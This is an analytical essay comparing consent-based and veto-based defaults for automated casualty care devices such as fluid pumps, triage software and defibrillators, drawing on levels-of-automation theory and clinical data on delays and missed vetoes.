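# Act-unless-vetoed and recommend-and-wait defaults in automated casualty care devices

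## The two defaults and the devices they govern

Automated casualty care devices measure a wounded person's condition and then either treat the person or advise on treatment. Some are pumps that adjust fluids and drugs, and others are programs that propose who needs treatment or evacuation first. In *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, a review from the US Army Institute of Surgical Research, Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022) consider the pumps particularly useful in military and mass-casualty care, where medics often have more to do than their numbers and training allow. Designers of these devices must decide whether a device waits for a medic to confirm the action its software has chosen or goes ahead unless a medic stops it.

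Suppose a medic is tightening a tourniquet on one casualty's leg. A second casualty lies a few metres away with an abdominal wound, which a tourniquet can't treat. A device attached to the second casualty monitors blood pressure and controls a pump connected to a bag of blood. The pressure starts to fall, and the software calculates that the casualty needs blood now, at a certain rate.

Under recommend-and-wait, the device sounds an alert, shows the proposed infusion and leaves the pump off. If the medic confirms, the pump starts infusing blood. If the medic does not hear the alert, or hears it but cannot let go of the tourniquet, the pump stays off and the casualty's blood pressure keeps falling. Under act-unless-vetoed, the same alert comes with a countdown, and the pump starts when the countdown ends unless the medic presses a button to stop it.

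The sensor, algorithm and pump are the same in both cases. The only difference is that a recommend-and-wait device treats silence as refusal, while an act-unless-vetoed device treats it as permission. Engineers call the first default management by consent and the second management by exception. The veto window is the time between the announcement and the action, and the time-out is the moment when a device stops waiting for a reply. An act-unless-vetoed device times out when the veto window closes. A recommend-and-wait device may have no time-out and keep waiting.

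### Levels 5 and 6

Both defaults fall on a scale of automation first developed for undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control submersibles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they needed a way to describe how much of the work the computer did. According to Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Sheridan and Verplank built ten levels by assigning five verbs ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to either the person or the computer. A level of automation is a position on such a scale, which runs from a person doing everything to a machine acting without telling anyone.

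Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) gives the shorter version that Sheridan published in 1992. The table paraphrases it and applies each level to the pump on the second casualty.

| Level | The computer's part | On the second casualty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The medic takes the pressure and sets the drip by hand |
| 2 | Sets out every option | A screen lists all the available fluids and rates |
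| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists two or three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one rate, and the medic sets it by hand |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The pump starts when the medic confirms (recommend-and-wait) |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The pump starts after the countdown unless the medic stops it (act-unless-vetoed) |
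| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The pump starts and an alert follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The pump starts, and the medic finds out by checking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The pump starts, and the software determines whether to send an alert |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The pump runs and the medic has no say |

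The defaults are therefore neighbours. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of single operators in charge of four simulated drones, make the same match: consent at level 5, exception at level 6. For a medic who always answers in time, the step between them changes little, since a yes and a no have the same effect at both levels. (People may still judge a request differently from an announcement, which is something that experiments on supervising several machines have looked at.)

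Inagaki nevertheless draws an important line between levels 5 and 6. The human keeps final authority up to level 5, but may not from level 6 on. Level 6 thus conflicts with the principle of human-centred automation, which holds that a person must always have final authority over the machine. Inagaki doubts that the principle suits every occasion, and quotes the systems engineer Rouse's 1988 observation that people have the least capacity to spare for managing an automated aid when they most need it. This describes the medic with the tourniquet fairly well. Computer simulations by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki support Inagaki's doubt, at least on speed. They modelled operators dealing with a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, ahead of levels 5 and 7, while level 7 did best on the operator's mental workload.

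Much existing equipment is at level 4, decision assist, where the algorithm advises and a person changes the treatment. A closed-loop system changes the treatment itself, based on its own measurements. Avital and colleagues point out that the algorithm can be virtually the same in both, and that removing the requirement for a provider's approval is enough to make a decision-assist system fully autonomous. A manufacturer could therefore change the default without changing the algorithm, so good results for the algorithm, such as how closely it holds a target pressure, cannot settle which default the device should have.

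### Four stages of the work

A level describes how much is automated, but not which part of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Inagaki reports that a committee of the US National Research Council applied this idea to air traffic control. The committee wanted the first two stages highly automated, as they already were for radar and weather data, and human controllers to keep most of the decisions.

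A resuscitation controller, the kind of device in the scene above, can cover all four stages. It reads the blood pressure, compares it with a target, calculates an infusion rate and runs the pump. Medics aren't expected to approve a pressure reading, so the first two stages can run by themselves. The choice of default applies between calculating the rate and running the pump.

A triage recommender is software that uses vital signs and injuries to estimate how serious each casualty's condition is, then proposes how urgently they need treatment or evacuation. In the fourth stage, it only writes the category into a record, and people do the rest by carrying one stretcher before another. Treating the software as only an adviser can mislead, as the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS shows. TCAS issues instructions to climb or descend but cannot move the aircraft, so Inagaki puts it at level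 4. Yet pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, and may disregard the instruction only when they are sure it is wrong. If stretcher teams follow a triage list in the same way, a category that enters the list unless a medic objects is an action under act-unless-vetoed, even though the software does not move the casualties itself.

### Where the medic is

Silence can come from a medic in very different positions.

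The medic may be beside this casualty and able to see both the wound and the screen, but with hands and attention already occupied. The medic will probably reply, but perhaps late and without much thought.

The medic may be treating another casualty, as in the scene. The medic may hear the device's alert but cannot examine the casualty it concerns without leaving the other one, so an answer given from a distance is partly a guess.

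The medic may also be absent, whether wounded, dead, out of contact or gone ahead with the unit, and then waiting will not produce a reply. A level 6 device whose announcement reaches nobody is in effect at level 7 or above, because nobody can veto its action. A level 5 device can only monitor the casualty, and the blood attached to it goes unused.

In all three situations, the device receives no button press. Unless the designer gives it another way to distinguish the situations, such as by locating the medic, a default that suits an overloaded medic will also apply to a casualty whose medic is dead.

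### Two kinds of error and no safe stop

If nobody responds, a recommend-and-wait device can lead to an error of omission, which is harm from a needed action that nobody took. An act-unless-vetoed device can instead lead to an error of commission, which is harm from a wrong action.

Designers can overlook the harm caused by a machine's inaction because the machine did not malfunction. Inagaki's example is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew began to climb as soon as the ground-proximity alert sounded, but they failed to retract the speed brake they had extended for the descent. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting the brake and maximum thrust together.

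Bleeding is a harder case because the right action is seldom so obvious. *Evaluation of a Proportional–Integral–Derivative Controller for Hemorrhage Resuscitation* (Snider, Berard and colleagues, 2022) explains that blood loss reduces the heart's output and leaves the tissues with too little oxygen, and that the resulting oxygen debt is associated with worse outcomes. This harm builds up while a decision is still unmade. But until someone has controlled the bleeding, medics usually keep blood pressure low, because raising it can start the bleeding again.

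Snider and colleagues built both dangers into a test rig of pumps and water columns that imitates pigs' response to blood loss. In the rig's fast bleed, blood loss rises linearly from zero at a mean arterial pressure of 30 mmHg to 140 millilitres a minute at the 65 mmHg target. A casualty at 45 mmHg would therefore lose 60 millilitres a minute before clotting slowed the flow, and raising the pressure to the target would more than double that rate. If the pressure goes more than 5% over the target, the rig resets the bleeding to near its initial rate to imitate a burst clot. The team tested a controller at two settings. The cautious one rarely overshot but failed to reach the target in severe bleeding, while the aggressive one reached it sooner but often overshot. The tests show that tuning the controller to be more aggressive shifts the risk from omission towards commission without removing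 it, but they do not measure how often real clots burst, because the team programmed the penalty for overshooting.

Many machines can escape this dilemma by stopping. A factory robot can freeze until someone comes. The drones in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation could loiter in one place, although an aircraft falls if its flight controls stop working. An airliner that loses an engine during its take-off run can brake safely up to a certain speed, but beyond that the crew has to take off.

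A device treating a bleeding casualty often has no safe fallback. Switching the pump off leaves the blood loss untreated, and holding the last rate gives a dose calculated for a blood pressure the casualty may no longer have. A pause may do little harm for a while if a tourniquet has stopped the bleeding and the pressure is steady. Generally, though, stopping is itself a treatment decision, and Avital and colleagues grade it as one on a separate four-step scale. At the top step, the system chooses the type of therapy and decides when to start and stop it. None of the ten fluid systems in their 2022 review reached even the third step, at which the software sets its own target. All ten left these decisions to a clinician and so assumed that one would be available.

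A triage recommender has a similar problem. If it holds back a new category until someone confirms it, a casualty who has got worse stays in the old category, which is now wrong.

### The objection to a single number

The main criticism of level scales is that a single number doesn't show which task is automated. Cummings and Mitchell make this criticism of two earlier drone experiments. Controlling a drone involves keeping it in the air, navigating, and managing the mission, but the experiments used a single level for all three, which made it hard to tell which piece of automation had freed the operator's attention.

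Kaber and Endsley have some evidence that the difference matters. Their ten-level table assigns four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students used it in a simulation in which they cleared coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. They cleared the most boxes when the computer helped to carry out plans they had made themselves, and fewer when it also helped to generate the plans. Whether the person or the computer selected among the plans made no significant difference. The task was very different from a medic treating a haemorrhage, so the study is weak support for any particular pump design. It better supports the complaint, because a single number would have blurred the comparison.

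In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and question whether level frameworks predict human performance well, and whether they are useful to designers of highly automated systems.

The critics may be right about prediction, but the choice between levels 5 and 6 does not depend on it. Whoever writes the software has to specify what happens when no reply arrives, and a table that only divides up functions, like Kaber and Endsley's, has no column for that. The critics do establish that the choice has to be made separately for each task, which is also how Inagaki uses the scale. A closed-loop resuscitation controller changes its infusion rate far too often for a medic to confirm every change. Starting the infusion and changing the target are separate tasks. Snider and colleagues included another in their tests, in which the pump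 switches to crystalloid, a salt solution, when the whole blood runs out after two units. A designer could reasonably let the controller adjust the rate on its own, require a medic's confirmation before the first infusion, and allow a veto on the switch.

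## Recommend and wait: the delay before a person confirms

Requiring a medic to confirm the first infusion delays treatment and creates a risk that the confirmation never comes. There is little direct evidence of how long the delay is, or how likely a missed confirmation is, for pumps in the field. The best substitute is evidence from automated external defibrillators (AEDs), the portable devices in stations and airports that treat cardiac arrest with an electric shock, because manufacturers sell them with both defaults.

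The rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's bare chest, and the AED uses them to analyse the heart's rhythm. It advises a shock if it detects ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, or a very fast rhythm that produces no pulse. A semi-automatic AED then waits for the rescuer to press a button, which is recommend-and-wait. A fully automatic AED gives a warning and shocks without a button press. This is close to act-unless-vetoed, although the veto is crude, since the rescuer would have to switch the device off or pull off a pad. (Wearable defibrillators, which have a button for holding off the shock, are a better example of a veto.)

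*The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, a review of devices for hospital patients, uses "automatic" for devices that shock without an operator and "automated" for those that only advise a shock, but most other authors call both kinds AEDs.

St John's *What's the difference between a semi or fully automatic*, a page from a New Zealand ambulance service, explains that both kinds of defibrillator determine whether the patient needs a shock. The person pressing the button on a semi-automatic device isn't checking the rhythm. The button gives people time to stand back and lets a rescuer who is ready deliver the shock immediately.

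### The steps between advice and treatment

Before a recommendation becomes a treatment, a person has to notice it, understand it, decide on it, reach the device and confirm.

Someone who has just attached an AED and is waiting for its recommendation easily notices it. The semi-automatic training device given to students in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (Beckers, Fries and colleagues, 2005) also sounds an alarm until someone presses the shock button. A repeated alarm helps a person who missed the first one, but not a person who is out of earshot or next to a running helicopter.

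How well users understand a device's instructions depends heavily on its design. In *Automated external defibrillator use by untrained bystanders* (2004), 64 volunteers each used one of four AED models on a manikin. With two of the models, every volunteer put the pads on the skin. With the other two, 50% and 44% of the pads did not go directly on the skin. Those mistakes came before any shock advice, but the device gives that advice through the same voice and pictures.

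An AED user has little to decide apart from whether anyone is touching the patient. Beckers and colleagues still consider sparing the user decisions in an unfamiliar and stressful situation an important benefit of the automatic mode. A medic whose device recommends a transfusion has a harder decision, because the blood pressure reading might be wrong or another casualty might need the blood more.

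The fourth step takes almost no time with an AED, because the device is within arm's reach of the person using it, but it may be the longest of the five for a medic who is holding a tourniquet on another casualty.

The last step is a single press, but people can still get it wrong. Three of the students in Beckers and colleagues' automatic group switched the device off while trying to press a shock button.

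### How often the confirmation never comes

Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, counted these failures in 1,114 AED recordings of real emergencies from 2012 to 2014. The devices advised a shock 1,091 times, and no shock followed in 59 cases (5%). The operator failed to deliver the shock in 33 of these cases and pressed the off button in 8. Someone had removed the AED in 17, and the remaining case had another cause.

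The 33 failures could have happened at almost any step. The patient goes without a shock whether the rescuer did not hear the prompt or heard it but hesitated.

Fully automatic AEDs would probably prevent fewer than half of the errors in AED use, although Zijlstra and colleagues suggest they may prevent most of them. Their counts add up to 129 errors, including wrong advice from the device, and they attribute 93 of these (72%) to the operator or the circumstances. A fully automatic AED would presumably have delivered most of the 33 missing shocks, but those make up only about a third of the 93. It could not have shocked a patient after someone had removed it or turned it off. Automatic operation also doesn't stop people from pressing the off button, as the three students show, because people who expect a shock button will look for one.

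*Retrospective analysis of shock decision and delivery* (2019) covers 41 real cardiac arrests treated with one fully automatic defibrillator model. All 26 patients with a shockable rhythm received an immediate shock. This is encouraging but weak evidence of an improvement over waiting for a person to confirm. If 5% of shocks were delayed or missed, 26 immediate shocks in a row would still happen about a quarter of the time. The researchers also relied on users to download and send in the data, so cases that went badly may be missing.

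### How many seconds it takes

*In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators* (Bocka and Swor, 1991) compared ambulance crews in neighbouring communities, some with fully automatic devices and others with semi-automatic ones. The time from correct lead placement to shock was 16.6 seconds with the fully automatic devices and 44.3 seconds with the semi-automatic ones. In the fully automatic group, 26% of patients survived to leave hospital, compared with none in the semi-automatic group.

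The survival figures are a weaker argument against waiting for confirmation than they appear, because the 28-second delay can explain only a small part of the 26-point gap. Smyth, van Goor and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support*, put the fall in the probability of survival at 3–6% for each minute before the shock. At that rate, the delay should lower survival by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

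The survival result could be due to chance, as it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). It could also reflect differences between the communities, because Bocka and Swor did not assign the devices at random. The two groups had similar response times, ages and proportions of witnessed arrests, but they could still have differed in the quality of chest compressions or hospital care. The semi-automatic devices were also better at detecting ventricular fibrillation, which should have helped the patients treated with them.

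That last finding also makes the 28-second delay harder to interpret. The two groups used devices with different detection performance, so the devices may also have taken different times to analyse the rhythm and charge. The devices, rather than the crews, might therefore have caused some of the delay. Bocka and Swor concluded only that the two kinds of device needed further comparison.

Beckers and colleagues avoided this problem by using one model of training device in two modes. They randomised 236 first-year medical students, half to each mode, and timed them from the start of a simulated cardiac arrest to the first shock. Students using the semi-automatic mode took 77.5 seconds, compared with 85.2 seconds for those using the other mode. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, the times were 55 and 59.6 seconds.

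The device's timing explains part of this. In semi-automatic mode it was ready to shock 18 seconds after it began analysing the rhythm, while in automatic mode it shocked at 21 seconds. A student who pressed the button at the first opportunity would gain three seconds. The semi-automatic group's lead was 7.7 seconds in the first test, so at least 4.7 seconds of it were unrelated to who triggered the shock. Beckers and colleagues suspect the software version and suggest that different timing of the voice prompts might change the result.

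An act-unless-vetoed device waits for a countdown before it acts, so a person who is ready and waiting can confirm a recommendation sooner than the countdown would end. Critics of recommend-and-wait can easily miss this advantage. A designer could give an act-unless-vetoed device the same advantage by adding a "go now" button.

In the guidelines, Smyth and colleagues write that simulation studies suggest fully automatic AEDs increase safety, reduce error and shorten the time to the shock. They cite two such studies, one with nursing students (Monsieurs, Vogels and colleagues, *A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation*, 2005) and one with members of the public. They do not cite Beckers and colleagues' result, so the claim about speed is less settled than it sounds. The guidelines recommend AEDs without preferring either kind, and Resuscitation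 Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) likewise describe both without stating a preference.

When the person at the patient's side has only one task, waiting for confirmation delays a shock by up to about half a minute, and roughly one advised shock in twenty is never given. The missed shocks seem more serious than the delay. Half a minute lowers the chance of survival by a few percentage points at most, but a patient who gets no shock has to wait at least until the next analysis, and may have no working device attached by then.

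### What the button press checks

The delay lets a person check things that the device cannot detect. An AED receives signals through two pads and can pick up movement. The fully automatic model in *Retrospective analysis of shock decision and delivery* gave motion warnings in 16 of the 41 cases. Four of these warnings were due to the patient regaining consciousness. The movement stopped after the warning in six cases and continued in four. But a motion warning does not identify who is moving, and a bystander keeping a still hand on the patient's arm might not trigger one. A rescuer can see the hand and ask the bystander to let go.

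Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers*, randomised 176 untrained members of the public to use a fully automatic or a semi-automatic version of an AED on a manikin while a bystander was touching its upper arm. The researchers counted a person as unsafe if they were touching the manikin at the moment of the shock.

The semi-automatic group did worse than the fully automatic group, contrary to the usual argument for the button. Both the rescuer and the bystander were safe in 34% of cases with the fully automatic AED and in 18% with the semi-automatic one. Rescuers were safe about equally often in the two groups, so the difference came mostly from the bystander, who was safe in 37% of cases with the fully automatic AED and 23% with the semi-automatic one. On its own, this difference in bystander safety could be chance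 (p = 0.07). Technical problems and breaches of the protocol also weaken the comparison, because they removed 26 participants and left groups of 68 and 82.

Hosmans and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The fully automatic AED gave extra instructions, and rescuers using the semi-automatic AED interacted less with the bystander. The second reason is more worrying for recommend-and-wait, because finding and pressing a button may use up attention that the rescuer needs for looking around. The first is easier to fix, since a manufacturer could put the same instructions into a semi-automatic device. Neither version did well, since somebody was touching the manikin in about two thirds of cases even with the fully automatic AED.

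Other simulations differ on how common the problem is. In *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, 85 of 90 participants failed to clear other people away before the shock, although some had a dispatcher guiding them by voice or video call. In Beckers and colleagues' first test, 92.4% of the semi-automatic group and 95.8% of the automatic group delivered a shock without touching the manikin, but these students worked alone and had nobody else to clear. People seem fairly good at keeping their own hands off but poor at clearing others away, which is the part of the check that most needs a human.

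In practice little harm seems to follow. Smyth and colleagues judge the risk to rescuers from an accidental shock to be low.

A person might also stop a treatment that the device has wrongly recommended. Zijlstra and colleagues do not present their results as a test of this, but their totals allow a rough one. The devices wrongly advised a shock 44 times and missed 26 shockable rhythms. In total, 67 shockable rhythms went without a shock. Subtracting the 26 missed rhythms leaves 41 cases in which the device correctly advised a shock but none was delivered. Since 59 advised shocks were not delivered, the other 18 must have followed wrong advice.

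| Advice to shock | Shock delivered | No shock delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,006 | 41 | 1,047 |
| Wrong | 26 | 18 | 44 |

Operators withheld 41% of the wrong shocks and only 4% of the right ones. Good judgement may explain some of this difference, for instance when a patient was plainly awake, but operator error may also have contributed. Operators' errors produced 28 of the 44 wrong recommendations, and Smyth and colleagues list continuing chest compressions during the analysis and removing the AED too early among the common mistakes. A rescuer who is pulling the pads off could both spoil the analysis and prevent the shock without having decided that the recommendation was wrong.

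Even on the generous reading, confirmation was a bad trade-off for these patients. It prevented 18 wrong shocks but also 41 right ones, and only 2 of the shocks that followed wrong advice changed the heart's rhythm. Confirmation could be more worthwhile for a pump, because a wrong infusion continues until someone stops it and can raise the blood pressure enough to restart bleeding. The AED result therefore applies best to treatments that, like the shock, are brief, urgent and usually harmless when given by mistake.

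### When the medic is somewhere else

The confirmation delay for an AED user is a lower bound for a medic who is treating another casualty. The comparison is between the same medic in two places, and moving the medic away from the casualty makes none of the five steps shorter and most of them longer. It therefore holds even if medics are quicker than members of the public, as they may well be. In Beckers and colleagues' first test, students with some medical education reached the first shock in 73 seconds and the others in 83.

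The AED user has just attached the device and expects a recommendation, whereas the medic may have attached the pump ten minutes ago and treated two other casualties since. The medic has to notice the alert among other alerts and the noise of the scene, remember which casualty it concerns and what state that casualty was in, and decide whether to leave the current patient. If the medic needs another minute to finish a tourniquet and ten seconds to walk over, 70 seconds pass before the medic begins the steps an AED user takes to confirm a recommendation.

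Missed confirmations are likely to grow faster than the delay, because a failure at any of the five steps causes one. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time, which happens to be close to Zijlstra and colleagues' figure. If a distracted medic manages 90% at each step, the chain succeeds only 59% of the time. These step rates are invented, and real failures would not be independent, since exhaustion or noise affects several steps at once. But the example shows how a modest drop in success at each step can make missed confirmations routine.

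The bound covers delays and missed confirmations but not the resulting harm. Someone in ventricular fibrillation has no circulation, so every minute of delay is seriously harmful. A two-minute wait may do little harm to a casualty with a slow bleed but could do a great deal to one with a torn artery. The harm also depends on how often confirmation is needed. An AED user confirms one shock at a time, with a period of chest compressions between analyses, whereas decision-assist fluid therapy requires approval for every change of rate, so the delay recurs each time.

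A designer could shorten the chain by letting the medic confirm from a distance, on a wrist display for example. This removes the walk, and if the medic hears the alert, it might bring the delay close to that of an AED user. But it also removes most of the benefit of confirmation, because a medic twenty metres away can't notice that the infusion line has come out or that blood has soaked through a dressing. The medic sees only the device's measurements, which the software has already taken into account. Remote confirmation can still help if the medic has information the device lacks, such as that only one bag of blood is left and a worse casualty needs it. Otherwise, it adds delay and a chance of failure and provides very little checking.

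## Act unless vetoed: how a veto window works

The wearable defibrillator gives people a much better chance to veto a shock than a fully automatic AED does. Studies of the device provide the best medical evidence on how often a veto works, because they cover tens of thousands of patients.

The device is a vest with electrodes on the inside and a monitor at the waist. Cardiologists prescribe it to people whose risk of sudden cardiac death is high for a few weeks or months, often after a heart attack. Patients wear it day and night until their heart recovers or a permanent implant becomes appropriate. They are usually at home with no doctor nearby, and they hold the veto themselves.

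### From detection to shock

The vest treats ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. A patient can stay awake for minutes during tachycardia, but not during fibrillation.

*High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) describes the alarm sequence in the LifeVest, a wearable defibrillator made by the American company ZOLL. The software needs 5 to 6 seconds to recognise a suspect rhythm and 10 more to confirm it. The vest starts to vibrate about 15 seconds after the rhythm begins. A siren follows and gets louder, and then a recorded voice warns the patient that a shock is possible. According to a ZOLL brochure for physicians, the vest then releases a gel and warns bystanders before it delivers the shock.

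The shock comes at least 30 seconds after the software recognises the rhythm. *The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator*, by Reek, Burri and colleagues, gives a median time of about 45 seconds from the start of the rhythm to the shock. The five shocks listed in *Therapy optimization in patients with heart failure* came after 46 to 69 seconds.

Doctors can adjust the window. Reek and colleagues give a range of 25 to 40 seconds for fibrillation and 60 to 180 seconds for tachycardia, so patients get longer when the rhythm is less urgent. Ringquist, Bianco and Tung (2026), in *Heart Rate Threshold Settings for Ventricular Tachycardia in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators*, report default settings of 25 and 60 seconds. (The 25 seconds is below the 30-second minimum above, perhaps because the researchers start the clock at different moments.)

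The patient vetoes the shock by pressing and holding two buttons on opposite sides of the monitor. When the patient lets go, the warnings resume, and the vest delivers the shock if the rhythm continues. ZOLL's *Clinical Update* describes a patient whose heart went into tachycardia at 204 beats a minute five days after he left hospital. He was conscious and used the buttons to delay the shock for some time. After he lost consciousness, the vest delivered a shock that ended the tachycardia.

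### How often a wrong shock gets through

Kovacs and colleagues collected 10,653 alarms from 456 Swiss patients, who wore the vest for two months on average. Most alarms involved a detected rhythm of less than 30 seconds, and the researchers examined the 2,996 that lasted longer. Of these, 111 came from a dangerous rhythm. Patients held off the shock in 89 of those episodes, 17 ended in a shock, and 5 were too brief to count as sustained. Nearly all the other long alarms were artefacts, meaning false signals from causes such as poor skin contact, and the rest were fast rhythms from the upper chambers. (The published categories add up to 3,012 rather than 2,996, a difference too small to affect the argument.) The researchers found no inappropriate shocks, which are shocks for anything other than a dangerous rhythm.

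That zero was probably partly luck. The only large randomised trial of the vest, VEST, assigned 1,524 people to wear it after a heart attack. UCSF's *Wearable Defibrillator Lowers Sudden Cardiac Death, But Only When You Wear It* (2018), a summary from the university that led the trial, reports appropriate shocks in 20 people (1.3%) and inappropriate ones in 9 (0.6%). *Sudden cardiac death in newly diagnosed non-ischaemic or ischaemic cardiomyopathy* (Duncker, Marijon and colleagues, 2025), a ZOLL-funded study of 19,598 German patients, reports that 105 (0.5%) received an inappropriate shock. At that rate, a group of 456 patients would include two or three such people on average, and none about 9% of the time.

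Rates per month of wear have been published for two other wearable defibrillators. ACC's *Wearable Defibrillator for Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2024) covers an adhesive patch that delivered 11 shocks, 9 of them appropriate. MedAxiom's *Largest Real-World Study of Wearable Defibrillators Confirms Strong Effectiveness and Safety Performance* (2025) is an announcement about the ASSURE vest from its maker, Kestra. The German rate in the table is the study's 150 inappropriate shocks divided by its 3,538 patient-years.

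| Source | Device | Patients | Patients with an inappropriate shock | Inappropriate shocks per 100 patient-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovacs and colleagues | LifeVest | 456 | 0 | 0 |
| UCSF (VEST) | LifeVest | 1,524 | 9 (0.6%) | Not given |
| Duncker and colleagues | LifeVest | 19,598 | 105 (0.5%) | 0.35 |
| ACC | Adhesive patch | 305 | Not given | 0.36 |
| MedAxiom | ASSURE | 21,612 | Not given | 0.65 |

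Two reports from 2026 give similar rates. In *Risk for sudden cardiac arrest in patients with newly diagnosed tachycardiomyopathy*, Duncker, Marijon and colleagues studied 1,056 of the German patients and found that 7 had received an inappropriate shock. In *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno cite a range of 0% to 2% of patients across studies.

The ASSURE vest's rate of inappropriate shocks was nearly twice the German rate, which is surprising because the vest rarely raises a false alarm. In Kestra's study, 94% of patients never had a false shock alarm, whereas 71% of the Swiss patients had at least one alarm of some kind. The patients, settings and methods of review differed, so the higher shock rate may have nothing to do with the vests themselves. But the few false alarms left after better filtering may be the persistent ones, or patients who have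 never heard the alarm may be slower to stop it.

A low rate of wrong shocks doesn't show that the vest saves lives. Matteucci, Bonanni and colleagues (2026) report in *Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at Transient Risk of Sudden Cardiac Death* that 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the control group in the VEST trial died of arrhythmia, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants had stopped wearing the vest, and only 12 of the 48 people who died in the vest group had it on at the time.

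### False alarms multiplied by missed vetoes

The detector in the LifeVest is wrong far more often than it is right, and wrong shocks are rare mainly because patients stop them or the alarms end by themselves. The basic sum is:

wrong actions = false alarms × share of vetoes missed

This calculation needs a third factor, the share of false alarms that would lead to a shock if nobody intervened, because it currently counts all of them. Many would not, since the vest keeps analysing the rhythm during the warnings and withholds the shock if the signal returns to normal. In *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2024), a study of 134 patients in Berlin, 39% of the 3,019 false alarms ended without a button press. Patients stopped the other 61% with the button, and no inappropriate shock occurred. Some of the alarms they stopped would presumably have ended anyway.

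The Swiss registry had 2,885 long alarms without a dangerous rhythm. The table applies the calculation to these alarms for a patient who misses one veto in a thousand and for a medic who misses three in ten.

| Share of long false alarms that would run on to a shock | Wrong shocks, patient missing 1 in 1,000 | Wrong shocks, medic missing 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 866 |
| Half | 1 | 433 |
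| One in ten | Fewer than 1 | 87 |

The patient's figure is roughly what the German data imply. If German patients had long false alarms as often as Swiss patients, they had about 134,000 of them, and 150 of those, or about one in 900, ended in a shock. The medic's figure is an assumption, based on somewhat fewer failures than the 41% that result when a medic manages each of five steps nine times in ten. Experiments with simulated aircraft give a better idea of how busy supervisors use a veto.

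Even in the bottom row, the medic would let through 87 wrong shocks, five times the 17 right ones that the Swiss patients received. Both columns use the same detector and window, so a manufacturer can't expect a device's good safety record under one kind of supervisor to carry over when another kind holds the veto.

Better detection would help, but when dangerous events are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false detections. *A wearable cardioverter defibrillator with a low false alarm rate* tested the ASSURE vest on 130 patients with its shocks and alarms disabled. Of the 163 episodes the vest detected, 4 were dangerous rhythms.

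A resuscitation controller should do better on this count because medics would attach it to people they already believe are bleeding, so a larger share of its announcements would be right. But a moving stretcher could disturb a blood pressure reading much as a loose electrode disturbs a heart tracing, so the calculation needs a false alarm rate from real evacuations, not from a laboratory.

### What silence is evidence of

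The vest's designers gave the veto to the patient, whose silence is evidence of unconsciousness. Someone in fibrillation cannot press a button, while someone who is awake and alarmed by a siren almost always can. Suppose an awake patient fails to answer once in a thousand times and an unconscious patient never answers. Silence then multiplies the odds that the patient is unconscious by a thousand.

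Dangerous rhythms caused fewer than 4% of the long alarms in Switzerland, while 395 of the 545 shocks (72%) that the German vests delivered were appropriate. Alarms that ended by themselves explain some of this difference, but patients' vetoes probably explain much of it.

Duncker and colleagues go further and treat an appropriate shock as equivalent to a cardiac arrest, because a conscious patient would have pressed the buttons. Ringquist and colleagues' data suggest that this is too strong. Among 676 patients whom the vest appropriately shocked for tachycardia, the records show a loss of consciousness in 50% of those with the faster form and 30% of those with the slower one. Some records may be incomplete, since the information came from patients, relatives and physicians. Still, 24% of the faster group and 36% of the slower group had used the buttons during the episode, so many patients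 were awake for at least part of the warning and were still shocked.

The veto also lets a patient stop a shock when the detector is right. In a European registry that De Sensi and colleagues describe, 22 patients held off 47 shocks. In 24 of those cases, the software had correctly detected sustained tachycardia, but the patient was awake and could tolerate it. Nobody knows what would have happened to these patients with a shock, or to the patients who were shocked if they hadn't been.

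A medic's silence isn't connected to the casualty's condition in this way. A medic who misses three announcements in ten while putting a tourniquet on someone else misses them whether or not the casualty needs blood. If that medic were responding to the Swiss alarms, and again assuming that every alarm would lead to a shock unless someone stopped it, 33 of the 111 real alarms and 866 of the 2,885 false ones would go unanswered. Real alarms would make up just under 4% of the unanswered ones, the same as their share of all the alarms. A medic who has looked at the casualty and agrees with the device will also stay silent. That silence is some evidence in favor of treating, but the device can't distinguish it from the silence of a medic who never heard the announcement.

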